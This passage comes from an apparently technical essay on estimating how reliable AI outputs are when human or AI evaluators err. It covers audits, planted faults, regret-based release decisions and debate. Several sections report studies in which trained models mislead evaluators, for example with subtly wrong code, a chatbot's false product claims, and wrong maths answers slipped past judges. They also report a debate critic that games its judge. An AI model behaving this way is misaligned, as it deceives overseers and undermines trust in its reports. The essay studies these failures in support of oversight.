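Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models barely became more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the gap. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for real correctness, it misled evaluators far less often.

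In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passage. In the one setting they reran with the full text and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that withholding the passage was realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long document either.

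Given the criticism, the figures for the question task are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. But the reply is somewhat persuasive for oversight, where the worry is that nobody supplying the reward can tell right from wrong. The programming result seems more reliable. The code shortened about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

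Newer experiments mostly use AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers, and a panel of three that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval was not inflated in this way.

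This would invalidate a bound that relied on the judge's earlier error rate. Suppose a developer assumed after training that the judge still approved at most 65% of wrong answers. With a 94% approval rate, the formula for separate error caps would imply that more than 80% of the answers were correct, four times the real figure.

Zhou prevented the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. When it could reason, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that the judge could accept. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first also cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%, but this only works for problems the judge can solve.

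A judge can become less reliable even when nobody trains against it, because training the policy removes the obvious failures first. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper about AI for robots, reports that an unchanged judge accepted 31.1% of one kind of failure before the policy improved and 50.0% of those that remained afterwards. Wrong approvals could still become rarer overall. If failures fell from 20% of attempts to 5%, wrongly approved failures would fall from about 6% of attempts to 2.5%. A cap on wrong approvals as a share of all attempts would still hold, but a cap on the share of failures that are approved would not.

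The original error rate poorly predicts what training will do. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model could learn to trigger the second error but not the first. A similar fault that occurred only half the time did no such damage, because exploiting it brought no advantage. So a developer needs to know what kind of errors a cap covers, and has to check the cap again on the trained AI's own outputs.

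### Deciding when the range leaves the question open

Suppose that between 85% and 95% of a coding agent's outputs are good. A good output is worth 1 unit, and a bad one that gets through costs 7. The developer can release the agent without checks, pay experts 0.8 units per output to catch every fault, or not release it at all. (All these figures are invented.)

| Choice | Value if 85% are good | Value if 95% are good | Largest regret | Average value, all shares equally likely |
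|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without checks | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Release with expert checks | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

A developer who wants the best worst-case value will choose checks, which are worth at least 0.05 units per output. A developer who wants to minimise worst-case regret will release without checks. Regret is the difference between what a choice delivers and what the best choice would have delivered in the same circumstances. Checking could deliver 0.45 units less than the best choice if the agent is very good, while releasing without checks can fall short by at most 0.25. Averaging also favours release without checks if every share between 85% and 95% is equally likely.

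Choosing by regret or by average does not guarantee safety. Release without checks is worse than no release if fewer than 87.5% of outputs are good, and the data allow that possibility. Regret counts a missed benefit the same as a harm. That is sensible for many ordinary products, and it isn't reckless as long as the figures include the full harm. If a bad output did 70 units of harm, worst-case value, worst-case regret and the average would all favour expert checks.

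If the only options were to release without checks or not to release, a developer minimizing worst-case regret would release whenever the midpoint of the range, here 90%, was above the break-even point of 87.5%. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a rule of this form for medical and other treatments when the data give only bounds on a person's chance of benefiting. It builds on work by Manski (2007) and Stoye (2009).

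### Why more labels do not settle a prior

Averaging requires a prior, which is a probability assigned to each possible value before the data arrive. The choice of prior usually matters less as data accumulate if the data can identify the answer, but this is not true within an identified set.

In the earlier two-world example, no number of labels could shift the odds between the worlds. The same holds for any two values v₁ and v₂ that Kline and Tamer would call observationally equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same distribution of data. Bayes' rule gives

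$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid \text{labels})}{P(v_2 \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid v_1)}{P(\text{labels} \mid v_2)} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)} \times 1$$

Labels can rule out values outside the set, but they never change the relative odds of complete explanations inside it.

Suppose two developers see the same 90% approval rate and accept the same 5% error cap. The first thinks every share from 85% to 95% is equally likely and releases the agent without checks. The second thinks labelers hardly ever reject good work, so spreads the probability evenly between 85% and 90%. Under that assumption, release without checks is worth 0 on average and expert checks are worth 0.075, so the second developer pays for checks. More labels showing 90% approval would not resolve their disagreement.

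A prior can still be reasonable if it rests on other evidence, such as past audits of similar work. Lazzati and Metelli do not use a prior because they assume the developer knows only which reward functions are feasible. If a decision depends on a prior, the developer should at least report how the decision changes under other plausible priors.

### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Critics often say that planning for the worst case gives up most of what an AI could do. Experiments by Wang and colleagues partly support this. They trained language models on a learned reward and scored them with a separate one that stood in for the true reward. Training for the best worst-case value reached a peak score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard methods that ignored the uncertainty. Training for the smallest worst-case regret did best, at 1.43.

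The earlier flattery example helps explain the difference. The learned reward puts the flattering answer 0.5 units ahead, although the correct answer is really 1 unit better. Suppose the developer allows for errors in the learned rewards that add up to at most 1.5 units, just enough to include the truth. The formulas in the paper then give these policies:

| Training goal | How often the AI flatters | Expected loss if the learned reward is right | Expected loss if the correct answer is 1 unit better |
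|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, taken at face value | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 67% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Best worst-case value | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In this case, planning for worst-case value ignores the learned ranking and is equivalent to choosing at random. That wastes information when the ranking is right, as it probably was for most answers in the experiments. Planning for regret still favours the answer that the reward model prefers, but less strongly. Planning for worst-case value does better when the ranking is wrong.

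Neither robust method removes the bias. Under the regret method, the policy still flatters two times out of three, and it would flatter every time if the error allowance were 0.5 units or less. Wang and colleagues choose a starting allowance from pilot runs and raise it as the policy drifts, which is sensible because errors tend to grow with drift. But pilot runs scored by people with the same bias would not show how large the allowance needs to be.

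*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each answer has a single reward. It instead uses the probability that people prefer one answer to another, so it can represent circular preferences. Its method looks for a policy with a high win rate against any competitor, under any preferences within a chosen distance of the estimated ones. If the true preferences lie within that distance, the method gives a lower bound on the policy's win rate, apart from a penalty term.

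Users choose the distance. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that they could base it on sampling error, but this would not protect against bias. In the flattery example, labelers pick the flattering answer 62% of the time, whereas unbiased ones would pick it 27% of the time. These rates are about 0.26 apart on the paper's scale, while a standard allowance for sampling error with 10,000 comparisons would be about 0.0004. The paper reports that its method had better worst-case results than a non-robust one in small games, and that AI judges preferred its summaries in five of six tests. Ahmed and colleagues state that these experiments do not verify any guarantee.

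The complaint about caution is therefore strongest when a developer plans for worst-case value over a needlessly large set. Planning for worst-case regret instead often helps, and so does adding a credible assumption that shrinks the set.

### Acting only where the set agrees

A developer can also let the AI act on some cases and abstain on others. Suppose an agent needs to get at least 87.5% of its work right to be worth using without checks. The bounds on its accuracy are 93% to 99% for formatting fixes, 82% to 92% for new features, and 40% to 100% for security patches. The agent can make formatting fixes without checks, because that whole range is above 87.5%, while experts check the rest.

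An overall error cap gives the widest bounds for the smallest slices, which also take the least effort to check in full. If security patches make up 2% of outputs and each check takes 0.8 units of effort, checking every patch takes 0.016 units per output, averaged over all outputs. Checking every new feature would take more, since there are presumably many of them.

Abstaining works only if the AI or the developer can recognise the doubtful cases, the experts don't share the labelers' bias, and the system can wait safely. A coding agent can leave a patch unmerged overnight, but a system steering a vehicle cannot stop to consult anyone, so its fallback action needs its own guarantee.

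## Which assumptions an oversight regime could check

Anyone deciding which of an agent's outputs need expert checks has to rely on bounds, which depend on assumptions. A developer can make some of these assumptions true by design. The labels can show that others are false, and an audit can quantify a few more. The available data would look the same whether or not the rest held.

### Assumptions that a design makes true

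Randomisation is the main way to make these assumptions checkable. Showing answers in random order makes the labelers who see answer A first comparable with those who see it second. Assigning cases at random makes different labelers' cases comparable, and choosing labels to audit at random makes the audited labels representative. None of this requires assumptions about human psychology, only that the developer followed the procedure, which an outsider can check from a log of the random draws.

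The guarantee covers only what the developer randomised. Labelers who skip tasks can invalidate it, as may have happened in Copilot Arena, where users ignored nearly all the suggestions. Random assignment also establishes only one of Goldin and Reck's assumptions about framing. It doesn't show that someone who makes the same choice in both orders prefers what they chose.

### Assumptions that the labels can refute

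If no value of the target fits both the labels and the assumptions, the identified set is empty and at least one assumption is false. In a finite sample, the developer has to allow for chance. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer measure how far the observed shares would have to move before the assumptions fitted. With k possible answers and N labels, they reject the assumptions at the 5% level if that distance is more than

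$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2N}}$$

If labelers approve at least 95% of good outputs and at least 95% of bad ones, as assumed earlier, their overall approval rate should be at least 95%. An observed rate of 90% is 5 points too low. With 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a gap of more than about 1.5 points is enough to reject the assumptions, so they are rejected here. With 100 labels the threshold is about 15 points, so the same 5-point gap could be chance.

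The logistic choice model is testable too. If labelers pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time. A very different share would refute it.

But an assumption can pass such a test and still be false. The labelers in the flattery example, for instance, fit the logistic model exactly. Assumed error rates can also pass when they are wrong. The earlier rates (30% of bad outputs approved, 2% of good ones rejected) are consistent with any approval rate between 30% and 98%. If the observed rate were 90%, they would imply that 88% of outputs are good. But if labelers actually approved 60% of bad outputs, the same 90% would mean that only 79% are good. More labels would measure the approval rate more precisely, but they would not show which error rates are correct.

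### What an audit can estimate

To learn how often labels are wrong, the developer needs better judgements of some of the same outputs. Suppose experts recheck 300 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. If a share e of all labels were wrong, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-e)^{300}$$

This equals 5% when e is 0.99%, so the audit supports an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For an audit of n labels that finds no errors, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. If the experts had found three errors, the limit would have been about 2.6%.

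If at most 1% of the labels are wrong, and 90% of a very large number of them are approvals, the true share of acceptable outputs is between 0.89 and 0.91. The experts' 300 verdicts alone would give a range of roughly 0.87 to 0.93, which is more than three times as wide. So the cheap labels are still useful, as long as the audit shows that they are nearly always right.

The developer doesn't have to audit every output with the same probability. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use an established estimator that allows for unequal chances:

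$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - f_i)\right]$$

Here f is a prediction of the experts' verdict on an output, φ is the output's chance of an audit, R is 1 if experts audit it and 0 otherwise, and Y is their verdict. When outputs have a 12% chance of an audit, each correction counts about eight times, because each audited output also represents similar ones that nobody checked. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as no prediction uses the experts' verdict on the same output.

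Random audits are much safer than measuring an AI judge's error rates once and reusing them. In simulations with four AI agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing the error rates led to average errors of up to 0.245 in the agents' estimated success rates, and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest average error was below 0.003. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated a harder test, in which every AI judge failed on the same 8% or so of cases. The audits still gave valid results, since worse judges only increased the number of human labels needed. Both papers treat the human verdicts as correct.

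*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate a judge's error rates, then builds those rates into a certification test that limits false positives. That limit depends on the human labels being accurate and on the judge making similar errors in the cases under test.

### What a clean audit leaves open

The 1% figure is an average over cases like those in the sample. If security patches make up 2% of outputs, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Six correct labels are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. To support a 1% limit for security patches, the developer needs to audit about 300 of them and find no errors. A developer who wants to be 95% confident about 20 slices at once needs about 600 clean labels from each, because each extra slice adds another chance of a misleading result. Supporting a limit of one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000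 labels without a mistake.

The audit also measures how often labelers catch bad outputs less precisely than it measures their overall accuracy. If 30 of the 300 outputs are bad and labelers rejected all 30, they could still be approving up to about 10% of bad outputs in general. Experts can learn more by sampling more of the outputs they expect to be bad, provided they record each output's chance of being selected.

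A developer must also fix the sample size in advance or use a method that allows early stopping. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone looked at the interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider on average.

### When auditors share the bias

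So far, the experts have been right about everything. Suppose that they notice only a share h of labelers' mistakes. Then a clean audit of 300 labels supports a limit not of 1% but of

$$e \;\le\; \frac{0.01}{h}$$

The limit is 2% if the experts notice half of the mistakes and 10% if they notice one in ten. If the experts judge by appearance, as the labelers do, h is close to zero and the audit gives no useful limit.

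Medicine has a well-documented example of a faulty reference. Manufacturers of rapid COVID-19 tests had to compare them with a laboratory test that itself misses some infections. Studies of the widely used BinaxNOW test reported that it missed 8.3% of infections in interim results and 15.4% in final ones. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* assumes, from other research, that the laboratory test catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. In the final results, the rapid test found 84.6% of the infections that the laboratory test caught, or about 76% of all infections. It may also have found some infections that the laboratory test missed, but few people had a positive rapid test and a negative laboratory test, so its real miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

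The same correction could work for labels if someone knew the experts' error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for correcting an AI judge's measured error rates when the human reference is imperfect. It assumes that the human and the AI judge err independently given the truth, which would be false if both were biased toward confident answers. The medical bounds don't need independence, which is a good reason to prefer a range here.

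### From cases people can check to cases they cannot

Experts may be unable to judge some outputs at all. Suppose these make up 20% of the total, and the audit puts the acceptable share of the others between 0.89 and 0.91. The acceptable share of all outputs is then between

$$0.8 \times 0.89 = 0.71 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.91 + 0.2 = 0.93$$

A larger audit could remove the small part of this width that comes from the labels. The other 20 points would remain.

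Assuming that these judgements are missing at random would close the gap. Under the weaker assumption that the AI does at most δ worse on these cases than on the rest, the lower bound is 0.89 − 0.2δ, or 0.83 if δ = 0.3. No audit can estimate δ, because an audit contains only cases that somebody could judge.

A developer can still test this kind of extrapolation by withholding the answers to the hardest cases that experts can check and predicting them from the easier ones. Failing the test would be strong evidence against extrapolating further. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges of web agents that gives reason for concern. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. In one of Ameur and colleagues' own examples, nobody had checked the judge's accuracy on a fifth of the cases. The bounds on the success rate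 ran from 0.445 to 0.645 and contained the true rate of 0.525, while extrapolating from short runs gave 0.431. Passing the test would be weaker evidence in favour of extrapolating, because the cases that no expert can check may differ from the easier ones in a way that the hardest checkable cases don't.

### Planted errors

A developer can plant faults to measure how often labelers or auditors miss them. This doesn't require a perfect judge, because whoever planted a fault knows it is there.

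Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is discouraging for anyone who judges coding agents by their logs, since an error hidden from a log is also an omission.

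Suppose labelers did as well as the best system and approved 29% of bad outputs. If they also rejected 2% of good outputs and approved 90% of all outputs, the true share of good outputs would be 88%. But if they missed real faults twice as often as planted ones, the share would be 80%. The method adds the assumption that planted errors are comparable to those in real papers, and Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how they compare.

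The size of the planted flaws matters. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested an AI auditor that looked for flaws in medical risk models by querying them. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It missed only the smallest of the reversed effects, in which the researchers had made a risk factor count in the wrong direction. The three runs on each of the 24 flawed models always agreed, so the 72 runs amounted to only 24 independent tests, and the 95% interval for the auditor's success rate was 80% to 99%.

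Planted faults make a poor test if they aren't really faults. *Tampered ML* (2026) guards against this by showing human reviewers an original machine-learning experiment next to an altered one. The reviewers choose the sounder design, then learn what was changed and say whether it was a fair and consequential flaw. False alarms need a separate check, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed mistakes and false alarms for an AI system that checks research papers. The study planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see which ones the system missed, and checked 316 alleged mistakes in 60 published papers to see how many were real.

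After an AI has trained on labelers' approval, planted faults will probably be easier to catch than the faults left in its work, because obvious faults will be rare and nobody can plant a kind of fault that no one has thought of. A poor score on planted faults therefore shows that labelers are unreliable, but a good score is only weak evidence that they are reliable.

### Judging again once the outcome is known

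Some judgements that are difficult today will be easy in a month, when the code has crashed or the customer has received the product. Asking labelers to judge again at that point tests whether they understood what the AI had done.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that advises a customer choosing between three products, whose features only the chatbot can see. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, an unsuitable product −1, and a suitable one up to 1, depending on the price. A larger language model played the customers. When the simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on the ratings increased satisfaction, but the real value to customers fell below zero. The trained chatbot would, for example, claim that a television had the required resolution when it didn't. When the customers gave their ratings after learning more about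 the purchase, training increased both satisfaction and real value.

The researchers simulated the outcomes to avoid waiting for them or exposing people to bad advice. They argue that mistakes in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. This is a good argument about incentives, but the simulation can still be inaccurate. If it leaves out the fact that a product catches fire, the evaluator won't find out.

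Real outcomes avoid that problem but have others. Nobody learns whether rejected code would have worked, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Treating the second judgement as correct assumes that everything important is known by then.

### More evidence and help from AI

A simpler test is to give labelers more time or evidence. If they change many of their answers, their first answers were unreliable. If they don't, they may have been right, or they may lack something that the extra time or evidence didn't provide.

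AI systems can help people find evidence they would otherwise miss. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases that people lose because they never respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked the filings against seven requirements (n = 204). With an AI assistant, the share of flagged defects that were real rose or held steady for all seven requirements, and the share of real defects that reviewers found rose or held steady for six. Accuracy improved most on details such as the date of the last payment, where the assistant alone was much better than the reviewers. The study suggests looking for other tasks in which people can check an answer faster than they can produce one, but many of the outputs that worry overseers do not meet that condition.

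An adviser can also talk people out of correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. When it argued against a correct first answer, only 49% of final answers were still correct.

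Debate is meant to prevent this by having a second AI argue for the opposite answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. Accuracy with a single adviser was roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. The sceptical group also did better with debate than with one adviser, but that difference could have been due to chance.

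A larger set of experiments gives weaker support than its main result suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about unfamiliar technologies, choosing participants so that about half began with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But there were only two possible answers, so accuracy would also have risen from 41% to 50% if people had abandoned their beliefs and guessed. The debate percentages imply about 92 judgements, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Confidence-weighted votes by several people reached 65.3%, which is more convincing.

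Debate helped AI judges less consistently. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no artificial beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to use debate with an AI judge would have to test that particular judge.

Debate may be more useful in training than in one-off judgements. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts. With no opponent, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. With the critic, the judge also remained about as good at telling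 right answers from wrong ones, which bears on the worry that an error cap measured before training will fail afterwards.

However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it. The researchers found both the problem and the remedy because they could compare the verdicts with known answers.

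Debate adds the assumption that the correct side is easier to defend in front of this judge. All these studies test that assumption on questions with known answers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explicitly limits its question to such domains. Relying on debate for questions nobody can check means assuming that its benefits carry over, the same extrapolation as before.

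### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can try to make labelers behave like a preference model instead of finding a model that describes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a game where a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid. Participants learned the scoring rules, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers wanted them to judge each route either by the points scored or by regret, meaning how poor the decisions in it were.

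| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Did answers fit the intended model better? | Did the learned rewards lead to better play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the points or the regret for each route | 39–43 | Yes, for both models | Yes, for both |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes, for both models | Yes for regret, no for points |
| Taught the calculation in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes for points, no clear change for regret | Yes, for both |
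| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly for points, no clear change for regret | Yes, for both |

One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", while the comparison group said which path they preferred. Small changes in wording like these can make a difference, but with only nine or ten people in each group, chance could have strongly affected the results.

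In this game, teaching made the assumption true in the sense that the scoring rules stayed the same and people's answers followed from them in the way the model required. Answers from people who learned to count points fit the points model more closely than the comparison group's answers did, but the rewards learned from the point-counters' answers led to worse play. The researchers attribute the worse play to values that people's comparisons leave undetermined.

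Outside the game, nobody can compare the answers with known scoring rules. A developer could check only whether the labels fit the model for some set of values, and labels from people who overrate flattery can fit it perfectly. Teaching might also lead labelers to apply the teacher's values instead of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how people turned points into choices, but did not try to make them resist flattery or notice hidden errors. Using their approach for real labels requires the further assumption that teaching changes how people express their values but not which values they express.

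### The main assumptions compared

The figures in this table come from the running example, in which labelers approve 90% of outputs.

| Assumption | How it narrows the bounds | What could refute it | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of answers is random | Makes the groups that see each order comparable | Records of the random draws | Whether people who skipped the task differ from those who answered |
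| At most 5% of labels are wrong | From 0–1 to 0.85–0.95 | An audit that finds more errors | Errors that the auditors share, and rare slices without their own audit |
| Labelers approve at most half of bad outputs and reject at most 2% of good ones | From 0–1 to 0.80–0.92 | An audit or planted faults | Faults unlike those that anyone planted or found |
| Labelers never reject good outputs | Caps the share at 0.90 | One confirmed rejection of a good output | Good work that auditors also reject |
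| The AI does at most 30 points worse on the 20% of cases that nobody can judge | Raises the lower bound from 0.71 to 0.83, after a clean audit of the rest | Outcomes that become visible later | Cases whose outcomes never become visible |
| People who choose consistently prefer what they choose | Gives a range for the share who prefer an answer | People who reverse their choice once they know the facts | Mistakes that people never discover |
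| Labelers err independently | Can determine every error rate | A poor fit with four or more labelers, or an audit that finds shared errors | A shared bias that also misleads the auditors |
| The developer knows what labelers thought the AI had done | Can determine the return function | Asking labelers what they think happened | Beliefs about events that nobody asked about |
| Choices follow the logistic model | Determines differences in value | Choice shares that break the model's pattern | A bias that acts like extra value |

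### What outsiders need to recompute a bound

Outsiders can't recompute a bound from an approval rate and a statement that experts checked the labels. They would need at least:

- each labeler's answer to each output, with a code for the labeler, the order of the answers and any refusals to judge;
- the rule for choosing outputs to audit, each output's chance of selection, and the rule for stopping;
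- the experts' verdicts in each slice, including the number of outputs they couldn't judge;
- every planted fault, including those that labelers and experts missed;
- each assumed limit, with the evidence for it;
- the version of the AI that produced the outputs, and the mix of tasks it faced.

Vote totals are not enough, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show with a dataset in which three AI models judged whether responses were toxic. For 1,000 responses, the dataset records each model's answer, and combining these answers with the models' measured accuracy puts the toxic share between 50% and 71%. With only the number of "toxic" votes for each response, the range widens to between 35% and 73%, because the totals don't show which votes came from the most accurate model. For another 28,194 responses, the dataset keeps only the totals, and the range is 55% to 100%.

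They also recommend replacing each measured accuracy with the lowest value the evidence supports. This widens the first range to 47–74%. The audit data should be separate from the data used for the main estimate, so a developer has to publish which outputs it used for each purpose.

Publishing the full records can expose users' conversations, and planted faults stop working once labelers know them. A developer could instead give the complete records to an outside auditor in confidence and publish the assumptions, the summary counts and the calculation. Other people could then rerun the calculation with different limits, although they would have to trust the auditor about the records.

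Researchers differ in how much of their material they release. Litvak released the altered papers, the errors and the systems' outputs, and Carro and colleagues released their data and code. But the mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues used are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison with the true answers.

Rules for medical tests require part of this disclosure. According to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance requires studies to report confidence intervals for a test's accuracy. Those intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the reference test. The agency initially wanted rapid COVID-19 tests to catch at least 80% of infections. The BinaxNOW test's reported rate of 84.6% met this requirement, but bounds that allow for errors in the reference test put the real figure between 76.1%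 and 80%. Computing these bounds required only the paired results of the two tests and outside evidence on how often the reference test, a laboratory test, misses an infection.
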